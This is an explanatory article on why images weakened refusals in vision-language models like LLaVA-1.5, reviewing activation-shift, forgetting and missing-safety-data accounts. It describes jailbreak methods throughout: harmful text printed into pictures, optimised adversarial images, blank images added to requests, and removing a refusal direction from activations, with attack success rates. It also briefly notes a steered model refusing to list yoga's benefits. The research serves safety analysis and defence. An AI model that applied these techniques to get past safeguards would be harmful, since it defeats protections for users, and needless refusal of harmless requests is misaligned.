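# Why adding an image weakened refusals in vision-language models: activation shifts and missing safety data

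## How images enter an aligned language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model, the backbone, which has often already been trained on text to refuse harmful requests. In many VLMs of 2023 and 2024, those refusals weakened when an image came with the request, and the models answered instructions that they refused as text alone. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that even a blank image could have this effect.

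From late 2024 onwards, interpretability researchers, who study the internal computations of neural networks, looked for the cause of the weakened refusals in the models' activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. According to the activation-shift account, an image moves these vectors out of the region in which the backbone refuses. According to the simpler missing-data account, the models never learned to refuse inputs with images because safety training contained none. A third explanation, the forgetting account, is that training on images and text erased part of the backbone's safety training. The first two accounts overlap, because activations could land in the wrong region as a result of no training having corrected where they land. It is therefore hard to say whether the weakened refusals alone ever favoured the activation-shift account.

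### One request through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the early evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a simple design. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from the CLIP image encoder, a small connecting network (the projector) and the language model Vicuna v1.5 as the backbone. A user might upload a photograph of an office to such a model and type a request for a phishing e-mail aimed at the staff.

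The encoder takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 squares. It outputs one vector of visual features for each. The backbone cannot use these vectors directly, because they belong to a different space from its word vectors. The projector translates them. In the first LLaVA, which the same group described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix $W$:

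$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ is the visual features and $H_v$ is the visual tokens. Each visual token has the same length as the backbone's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and keeps the rest of the scheme.

A tokenizer splits the typed request into word pieces, and the backbone looks up a stored vector for each piece. Each text token therefore starts as one of a fixed list of vectors, while a visual token can lie anywhere in the space. The model then joins the visual and text tokens into a single sequence, a step that *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes as plain concatenation. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

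From here on, Vicuna processes the image and text positions together in the same layers. The smaller version, with seven billion parameters, has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Whether the answer starts with "I'm sorry" or with a subject line for the phishing e-mail depends on that vector.

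### What the training stages changed

Vicuna v1.5 is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that its developers fine-tuned on about 150,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT from the ShareGPT collection. As Liu and colleagues point out, this was supervised fine-tuning only, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Meta's own Llama-2-Chat also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so calling Vicuna "safety-trained" is somewhat generous. Vicuna learned its refusals from text, presumably in large part from refusals that ChatGPT gave in the ShareGPT conversations.

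The makers of LLaVA-1.5 then added vision in two stages.

| Stage | Training data | Image encoder | Projector | Backbone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna v1.5 | about 150,000 text conversations | absent | absent | trained |
| LLaVA-1.5, stage 1 | 558,000 images with captions | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA-1.5, stage 2 | 665,000 samples, mostly with images | frozen | trained | trained |

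In stage 1, the model receives an image and a request to describe it, and training adjusts the projector until the frozen backbone assigns a high probability to the true caption. *Visual Instruction Tuning* compares this to training a visual tokenizer compatible with the language model. The projector learns to map images to embeddings that Vicuna can describe, and nothing in the objective concerns refusal.

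Stage 2 also updates the backbone. Its data come from ten datasets, which include conversations about pictures, questions about objects or printed text, region descriptions, and 40,000 text-only conversations from ShareGPT. None of the ten is a safety dataset. If the mixture contains any refusals of harmful requests, they are probably in the ShareGPT portion, which makes up about 6% of the total and has no images.

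Both rivals to the activation-shift explanation start from this recipe. Stage 2 changed the weights that produced Vicuna's refusals, as the forgetting account requires, and included almost no examples of refusing when an image is present, as the missing-data account requires. When Liu, Shang and colleagues test "the backbone" of LLaVA, they give the finished VLM a request without an image, so they are testing Vicuna as changed by stage 2, not the original Vicuna.

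### Counting refusals

A refusal is a response that declines the request. To measure how often refusals fail, researchers submit a set of harmful requests and report the share that the model answers, called the attack success rate (ASR) or unsafe rate. If a VLM answers 120 of 200 requests, its rate is 60%. The rate depends partly on which person or program judges whether each response counts as an answer.

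The simplest way to detect refusals is to search answers for set phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a string such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because this method doesn't show whether the remaining answers are harmful or even coherent, they added a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two groups whose activation measurements matter most for VLMs used different scoring methods, so their percentages are not on the same scale. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, scored ASR with refusal keywords, while Liu, Shang and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to classify each response as safe or unsafe.

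Different judges can give quite different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two text models under one attack. The ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and model, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Keyword matching missed 7 of the 48 responses that the annotator counted as successes and included 27 that the annotator did not. For a judge that grades harm from 1 to 5, counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only the top grade gave 1.3%. Large differences between attacks were more consistent across judges. All eight put the ASR of a second, much stronger attack at least 58 percentage points above that of the first.

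Rankings of models also seem fairly robust. Across 79 models in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword judge gave higher rates than a model judge, but the two ordered the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order). Agreement between judges is worse for VLMs. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) compared keyword and model-based judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values mostly near or below zero. One possible reason is that a VLM may respond to the phishing request by describing the office, which neither refuses nor helps, but which a keyword list counts as a successful attack. A large rise in the unsafe rate between text and image versions of a request is decent evidence if the same judge scored both, but a gap of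 a few points between two papers is too small to be.

### Activations, differences of means and probes

Each position in the sequence carries a vector that the layers successively modify. Arditi and colleagues write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out details such as normalisation, layer $l$ does this:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(\mathbf{x}_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{(l)})$$

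The attention term brings in information from position $i$ and the positions before it, never from later ones; the MLP term then transforms each position separately. Only the last position can draw on the whole input, and the answer begins from it. This is why most studies record the last-token activation. For an input $t$ with $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)}(t) = \mathbf{x}_n^{(l)}(t)$$

In a real backbone this vector has thousands of entries. In an invented example with only two entries, a pair of harmful requests might give $(3, 5)$ and $(5, 5)$ at some layer, and a pair of harmless ones $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$.

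A difference of means summarises what separates the two sets. It is the average activation of one set minus the average of the other:

$$\mathbf{r}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{h}^{(l)}(t)$$

In the example, the averages are $(4, 5)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $\mathbf{r} = (3, 4)$, with length 5. Sign conventions differ between papers. The safety direction of Zou and colleagues runs from harmful to harmless, so here it would be $(-3, -4)$.

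A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. For two classes it has the form

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose training yields $\mathbf{w} = (1, 1)$ and $b = -5$. The harmful request at $(3, 5)$ then scores $3 + 5 - 5 = 3$, which gives a 0.95 probability of being harmful, and the harmless one at $(2, 1)$ scores $-2$, which gives 0.12. A new harmful request with activation $(2, 2)$ scores $-1$, which gives 0.27, so the probe misclassifies it as harmless.

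High probe accuracy on unseen examples means that a straight boundary separates the two classes at that layer. The model may not use this boundary when it refuses, and testing whether it does requires changing the activations and observing how the answers change.

### The refusal direction in text models

Arditi and colleagues ran that experiment on 13 text chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed differences of means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template position after the instruction, and kept the one vector that worked best on separate validation prompts. They then removed the component along this direction from the activations at all layers and positions:

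$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. In the two-number example $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful activation $(5, 5)$ has a component of 7 along it and becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$. The harmless activation $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$ too, so whatever told the two apart is gone.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but the intervention lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ at a single layer had the opposite effect, making models refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The same paper also reports a preliminary finding that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that make a model comply, suppress this direction. An input could therefore stop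 a model from refusing by shifting its activations, without changing its weights. This is roughly the mechanism later proposed for images in the activation-shift account.

"Largely controlled" is a fair but slightly loose description of the result. When the researchers built the removal into the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate on a standard benchmark was 79.9% without the model's default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but 22.6% with it. Vicuna was not among the 13 models, so applying this finding to LLaVA is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

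Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for vectors that produce refusals when added and answers when removed, while leaving replies to harmless prompts unchanged. They found several that work independently of one another, as well as cones of directions in which every vector controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to requests that are beyond the model's abilities or missing information. In one model, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful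 and harmless requests. Removal was more selective, since removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on several kinds of request unrelated to safety.

The most important complication for VLMs is that language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports. In Llama 3, shifting activations along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction could make the model refuse harmless instructions, but the two shifts led to opposite behaviour in a specially constructed prompting task. A vector calculated as the difference in mean activations between harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers mixes the two properties. If an image moves an activation along such a vector, the measurement alone doesn't show whether the model no longer represents the request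 as harmful or still does but answers anyway.

### The image embedding and the last-token activation

Most studies measure the last-token activation, which is different from the image embedding that enters the backbone. The image embedding consists of the 576 visual tokens at the image's positions, before the first layer. The last-token activation belongs to the final position, which holds text in LLaVA's format because the marker for the assistant's turn follows the image and the question. The image can affect this activation only through attention, layer by layer. Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted the activation at the top layer, and Zou and colleagues analysed it at successive layers.

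If the last-token activation for the phishing request is $(5, 5)$ as text alone and $(2, 2)$ with the photograph, the activation shift is $(-3, -3)$. Evidence that visual tokens lie far from all word vectors would describe the input, but it would not show that the last-token activation moves, or that it moves in a direction that matters for refusal. A blank image is also different from no image, because LLaVA-1.5 turns it into 576 visual tokens, as it does any other picture, and the last position can attend to all of them.

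## 2023 to early 2024: images weaken refusals that hold for text

Between June 2023 and March 2024, several groups used images in three ways to get VLMs to answer harmful requests. Some moved the harmful words from the text into an image. Some used an optimisation algorithm to compute an image that makes the model comply. Others left the harmful request unchanged and added an image. All three methods can raise the attack success rate, but they support different conclusions.

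Write $\mathrm{ASR}(I, T)$ for the attack success rate with image $I$ and text $T$, and $\varnothing$ for no image. Adding a blank image to an unchanged request measures

$$\mathrm{ASR}(I_{\text{blank}}, T) - \mathrm{ASR}(\varnothing, T)$$

The text is the same in both terms, so any difference comes from the presence of an image. Moving the harm measures something else:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(I_{\text{harm}}, T') - \mathrm{ASR}(\varnothing, T)$$

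Here $T'$ is a neutral rewording, and the image conveys the harmful phrase. If the model now answers, the image may have weakened its refusals, or the neutral text may have contained nothing to trigger them. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, raise this objection and add that images convey some harms badly. Fraud, for example, is harder to depict than a bomb, so a harmless answer may only mean that the model did not understand the harmful request.

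An optimised image leaves the text prompt unchanged, but it is found by searching for the worst case. A similar search produces adversarial suffixes that work on text models, so the success of optimised images doesn't show that ordinary images weaken refusals.

### Harmful words in a picture

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*, put 500 harmful questions on ten topics to six open models. They asked each question as text, then printed the harmful request in a picture with a neutral instruction alongside. They judged the answers by hand and counted a question as a success if any of five attempts worked, which raises all the rates. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 44.8% with text and 82.5% with the picture.

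That average covers very different models. MiniGPT-4, an open VLM that comes with several backbones, answered 83.4% of the text questions when it ran on an early 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, so it already refused few of them. With Llama-2-Chat as the backbone, adding an image raised the rate from 23.8% to 82.6%. On the seven topics where this version normally refused well, such as illegal activity and hate speech, the rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%. Forgetting cannot explain the rise, because MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the layer that connects the image encoder to the backbone and left Llama-2-Chat's weights unchanged. CogVLM went from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its text-only rate was low mainly because it often replied that the image did not contain the information, not because it refused.

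Gong and colleagues also ran a control on 50 questions, in which the model received all the words of the attack as text.

| Model | Plain question as text | Reworded request as text | Reworded request with picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32% | 60% | 92% |
| MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-Chat | 18% | 30% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 10% | 0% | 82% |

For LLaVA, 28 of the 60 points came from the rewording and 32 from moving the words into a picture. For MiniGPT-4, the picture accounted for 60 of the 72 points. The control rules out wording as the whole cause, but it doesn't show what a picture would do if the harmful words stayed in the text. A picture of the original question, with a plain request to answer it, gave 0% on LLaVA and 26% on MiniGPT-4, so printing the words was not enough by itself either.

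In the same paper, Gong and colleagues took an early look inside the models by plotting last-layer vectors for harmful and harmless questions with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in a plane. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two sets formed separate groups when the questions were given as text but overlapped when they were given as pictures. They concluded that visual embeddings match text embeddings in meaning but not in safety. The overlap may instead arise because the typed text is identical for every question in the picture condition. The vectors can then differ only through what the model reads in the picture, so some overlap is to be expected.

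In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) moved harmful content into images on a larger scale. They made 5,040 text-image pairs from 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios and tested 12 models, using GPT-4 as the judge. For each question, they turned a key phrase into a picture, as printed words, a generated image or both, and reworded the text to refer to it. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate was 41.0% with text alone and 71.5% when the key phrase was printed in an image.

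The averages understate the change, because in five scenarios, including financial advice and political lobbying, the text-only rate was already 79% or more. Liu, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Vicuna had little safety training on these topics. In the other eight scenarios, the average rate rose from 11% with text alone to 55% with the printed phrase, and the rate for illegal activity rose from 5.3% to 79.4%. Generated images without printed words raised the average for those eight only to 16%, probably in part because many did not convey the phrase.

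A low attack success rate in this benchmark does not necessarily mean that the model refused. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues counted refusals separately, they found that the open model IDEFICS stayed safe by writing irrelevant text, while LLaVA-1.5 rarely refused. The high attack success rates are also specific to the models of that time. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89% of requests in which only the image was harmful.

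### Images optimised as attacks

The earliest attacks in this period used images altered by an optimisation algorithm. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used such images to make aligned multimodal models produce profane or otherwise harmful text. The optimisation attacks on text available at the time were too weak to do this reliably to text models. Images are easier to optimise than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which lets an algorithm follow the gradient towards the target output, whereas text consists of discrete tokens.

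The experiment shows that a backbone's refusals can fail for some images, but it doesn't show whether a holiday photograph or a white square would have any effect.

### A blank image and an unchanged request

In March 2024, Li, Guo and colleagues tested the effect of a blank white image in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*. They collected 750 harmful instructions about violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and gave the same text to the original backbone, the finished VLM without an image, the VLM with a blank image of 500 by 500 pixels, and the VLM with a photograph related to the harm. They judged the responses with Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human feedback about harmful content. This preliminary test matters more for explaining the weakened refusals than HADES, the attack that the paper proposes and is best known for.

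| Model | Backbone | VLM, text only | VLM, blank image | VLM, harmful image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

With the blank image, LLaVA-1.5 answered 406 of the 750 requests instead of 196. The harmful words were still in the text and nobody had optimised the image, so the effect requires neither rewording nor harmful visual content. A harmful photograph added another 14 percentage points, so content does matter, but the blank image accounts for two thirds of the total rise.

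In the first two columns, the finished LLaVA-1.5, given text alone, answered slightly fewer harmful requests than the original Vicuna, so vision training had not erased its refusals of text, at least on these instructions. MiniGPT-v2 did lose some refusals. The share of harmful text requests it answered rose from almost zero to 8.7%, though adding a blank image raised it much more. MiniGPT-4's backbone was frozen during vision training, but a blank image still tripled its rate, from a low base.

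The closed models gave different results. GPT-4V answered 36 requests without an image and 29 with a blank one, so accepting images does not always weaken refusals. Gemini Pro Vision's rate rose by 23 points, but its text-only rate was zero in all five categories, possibly because Google's service handled text-only requests separately.

The blank-image control isolates the effect of having an image at all, but it doesn't show what causes that effect. A white square adds 576 visual tokens, which lengthen the input and differ from any word vector. They may also cue the model to comply, because an image almost always preceded a helpful answer in vision training. A control with 576 meaningless text tokens would have separated the effect of length from the other two, but none of the four settings includes one.

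An earlier result conflicts with the blank-image finding. In a pilot study for MM-SafetyBench, Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 harmful questions paired with random, irrelevant photographs. The attack success rate was about 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, no higher than with text alone. Only relevant photographs raised it. They inferred that a relevant image activates the vision-language alignment module, which had no safety training, and that otherwise the language-model backbone dominates and refuses. A blank image isn't relevant to the question, so on this theory it should have had no effect.

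LLaVA-1.5 answered only 10% of Li and colleagues' self-harm requests as text, but 31% with the blank image. This makes it less likely that refusals held in the pilot just because it used questions that LLaVA refuses firmly. The two groups also used different judges and different requests, and either could explain why their results differ. The safest conclusion is that an image without relevant content can weaken LLaVA's refusals, but did not do so in every test.

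*JailBreakV* (2024) compared kinds of image in a different setting, where the text already contained a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to overcome refusals. With one family of jailbreaks, the kind of image made little difference to LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR, which was 62.9% with natural photographs, 64.7% with noise, 62.0% with blank images and 65.2% with generated ones. Without a matching text-only rate, these figures cannot show how much the presence of an image contributed.

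### The three manipulations on the same requests

Li and colleagues also built up their attack in stages, so all three manipulations can be compared on the same set of requests. With the original text and a picture of the harmful keyword, LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 65.6%. When they replaced the keyword in the text with a neutral reference to the picture, the rate fell to 58.1%. They suspect that LLaVA-1.5 often misread the word printed in the image and took the request for a harmless one. Gemini Pro Vision reads text in images better, and its ASR rose from 34.4% to 51.3% with the same change.

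Adding a generated harmful picture raised LLaVA-1.5's rate to 78.5%, and adding an optimised image raised it to 90.3%. A figure of 90% for "images" therefore combines several effects, and LLaVA-1.5's rate was already more than half that with a white square.

### Taking the image away again

If an image suppresses refusals, removing it should restore them. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests with harmless photographs that are not needed for an answer. A typical item pairs a request for ways to hurt people with skis with a photograph of a skier. They ran five open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and had GPT-4 judge the answers before checking them by hand. With the photographs, all the models except Qwen-VL-Chat gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the photographs, all five gave harmless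 answers close to 100% of the time.

This is the test of an unchanged request, run in the opposite direction. It shows that these VLMs could still refuse such requests. Because the photographs fit the requests, it does not show whether irrelevant images have the same effect.

Removing an image also removes information, which matters when the harm is in the picture. Gou and colleagues therefore built ECSO, which replaces the image with a caption. The VLM first answers as usual, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption guided by the user's question and answers again from the caption and the question, without the image. On the MM-SafetyBench items that combine a generated picture with printed words, LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate rose to 86.4%. The paper gives the starting average as 32.1%, but its rates for the eight scenarios average 48.8%, and that figure also fits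 the improvement it reports.

The caption test changes more than whether the model sees the image. The caption also puts the harmful phrase back into the text, which gives the model familiar words to refuse, and the final prompt asks for a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" answer. To check the role of the image, Gou and colleagues left it in place beside the caption. On VLSafe, the harmless rate was then 85.6%, compared with 91.8% without the image and about 20% when the model answered directly as usual, so most of the recovery occurred with the image still visible. Keeping the image lowered the harmless rate more on MM-SafetyBench.

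Consistent with this, Liu, Zhu and colleagues also found that a text instruction to refuse unsafe questions lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 77.3% to 15.7% on a small version of their benchmark, with the images still there. An image made refusal less likely by default but evidently not impossible, and a reminder in the text could largely compensate.

Gou and colleagues ran two further checks on what the models had retained. LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 1,000 of its own answers as safe or unsafe with 95% accuracy, and including the image made little difference. The task was fairly easy because the safe answers came from ordinary instruction data and the unsafe ones from safety benchmarks, so the topic alone was a strong clue. They also replaced LLaVA's fine-tuned backbone with the original Vicuna for the step that writes the final answer from the caption. The harmless rate on VLSafe rose only from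 91.8% to 93.3%, which suggests that fine-tuning had removed little of this model's safety behavior.

### What the behaviour supported by mid-2024

*MultiTrust* (June 2024), a broad trustworthiness benchmark, reported that LLaVA-1.5 complied with 80% of harmful requests placed in images. It concluded that multimodal training can leave the base model's safety mechanisms "catastrophically compromised". The controls from March supported a narrower claim, that the backbone in several open VLMs could still refuse harmful text but something about image input prevented refusal.

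Explanations for why images weakened refusals were still conjecture. Gong and colleagues attributed the effect to visual embeddings that safety training had not covered. Li and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on images and text had damaged refusals, although their text-only results for LLaVA-1.5 showed no such damage. Gou and colleagues proposed that images shift the backbone's inputs away from the distribution on which it had learned to refuse. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested a similar idea on LLaVA's activations in October 2024. Attack success rates alone could not establish whether refusals weakened because of such a shift or simply because the models lacked safety data with images.

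## 2024: forgetting and missing safety data as explanations

Researchers in 2024 mostly attributed the weakened refusals to training. They thought either that vision training had erased the refusals (the forgetting account) or that safety training had never included images (the missing-data account). Developers who suspect forgetting can mix text-only refusals back into the training data, but fixing missing data would require new safety examples that include images.

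### Separating forgetting from the effect of the image

The forgetting account came from work on text models. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are ordinary instructions and nobody intends harm. In one experiment, which closely resembled building a VLM, the researchers connected Llama-2-7B-Chat to a CLIP image encoder and fine-tuned it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures.

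To find out how much a VLM has forgotten, one has to compare it with its original backbone on text alone. Write $\mathrm{ASR}_B$ for the original backbone and $\mathrm{ASR}_V$ for the finished VLM. The total rise from a backbone with text to a VLM with an image then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_V(I, T) - \mathrm{ASR}_B(\varnothing, T) = \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_V(\varnothing, T) - \mathrm{ASR}_B(\varnothing, T)}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ASR}_V(I, T) - \mathrm{ASR}_V(\varnothing, T)}_{\text{effect of the image}}$$

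In Li and colleagues' blank-image test, the total rise for LLaVA-1.5 was 25.2 percentage points: the image added 28.0 points and forgetting subtracted 2.8. For MiniGPT-v2, the total rise was 33.9 points, with 25.3 from the image and 8.6 from forgetting.

The split is imperfect because vision training might leave refusals strong enough for plain text but too weak to hold when an image is added. That loss would be counted in the image term. But it can't fully explain the effect of images, because they also weakened the refusals of MiniGPT-4, whose backbone stayed frozen.

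### Refusals of text before and after vision training

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured the forgetting term directly. They gave the same text-only prompts to three VLMs and to the original language models those VLMs were built on. They used 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, with and without an added demand to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", and 200 unsafe questions from XSTest. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 after removing training samples that a safety classifier had flagged.

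| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with forced opening | XSTest, unsafe questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8% | 73.3% | 22.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 49.8% | 5.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1% | 74.2% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7% | 63.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
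| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% |

Every VLM answered more harmful requests than its backbone, but the increase varied a lot. On plain AdvBench instructions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 16 more out of 500 than Vicuna. MiniGPT-v2 answered nearly a fifth of the instructions, while its backbone had refused all of them.

XSTest also contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. Vicuna-7B answered 74.0% of these and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2%. Vision training apparently made the model more willing to answer questions that sound dangerous, whether or not they are.

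Zong and colleagues attributed part of the loss of safety to harmful training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's training set, including sexually explicit text, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. Removing them improved XSTest results by only eight questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and seven for the larger model. For the 7B model, this reversed 4 points of the 17-point rise in the rate. Most of its loss therefore came from data that Llama Guard did not flag, which may have included harmful samples.

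The flagged samples mattered more for versions of LLaVA trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Before cleaning, the LoRA version of the 7B model answered 10.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 6.5% for the fully fine-tuned version. After cleaning, the rates were 6.0% and 5.8%. Zong and colleagues suspect that models trained with LoRA learn more readily from a few harmful examples than fully fine-tuned ones do.

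### A comparison with an image in it

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) stated the forgetting hypothesis most explicitly in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*. They treated refusing harmful prompts as a separate task, which a model may forget when it trains on other tasks, especially if it must also handle a new kind of input.

They compared three VLMs with their backbones: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat-7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat-7B. They used 40 questions from eight prohibited scenarios, both alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts that had worked on ChatGPT, for a total of 200 queries. The backbones received only the text, while the VLMs received each query twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a white image. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable.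 On a sample of 100 answers, their agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement).

All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA gave 27.5% more than Vicuna with the jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them. If these are percentage points, the difference without jailbreaks is about two or three of the 40 questions.

The weak point of the design is that the white image, which was meant to simulate text-only input, can itself weaken refusals. Since the VLMs were always tested with an image and the backbones never were, the comparison measures the total rise but doesn't show how much of it is forgetting. One of the paper's own results also suggests that the white image was not neutral, because with jailbreak prompts it led to more harmful answers than a relevant picture did.

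### Forgetting with filtered data

The best evidence that vision training can erase refusals comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper, *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They turned Llama-2-Chat-7B into a VLM using LLaVA's two training datasets, after removing every sample whose text Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe or whose image a detector flagged as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable. They tested the model without images to make the comparison with the original Llama-2-Chat-7B fair, and used Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the answers.

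| Test | Llama-2-Chat-7B | After vision training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SorryBench (text) | 6.5% | 26.2% |
| WildJailbreak (text) | 10.9% | 58.1% |
| Average, text | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Average, three multimodal benchmarks | not applicable | 96.2% |

The average for text is close to the WildJailbreak figure, so that benchmark evidently dominates the average. On SorryBench the rate rose by about 20 points, which is still a large loss of safety. The rates rose as training went on. General text abilities hardly declined, so the training seems to have weakened refusals in particular.

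The paper's multimodal ASR of 96.2% is weaker evidence of forgetting. The backbone cannot take images, so there is no earlier multimodal rate to compare it with, and the multimodal benchmarks use different requests from the text ones. Even a model that had forgotten nothing might have scored badly on them.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the loss inside the model by comparing the backbone's hidden states with the VLM's on harmful text questions. In layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had identified as important for the backbone's refusals, the cosine similarity fell to about 0.5. It fell further in later layers, to about 0.2, so low similarity alone does not identify the layers that matter for safety.

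Freezing layers during training was a better test of forgetting. The VLM lost less of its safety when the researchers froze layers 6 to 14, but freezing layers 15 to 31 did not prevent the decline. Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped mostly on text and only modestly on inputs with images. If forgetting had caused most of the failures with images, protecting the layers that support refusal should have helped more on those inputs.

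### How good is the evidence against forgetting?

Zou and colleagues later wrote that several studies had found only "minimal" safety degradation in the fine-tuned backbone, citing *The VLLM Safety Paradox* and *JailBreakV*. Both papers are relevant, but neither measured how often a fine-tuned backbone refuses text prompts.

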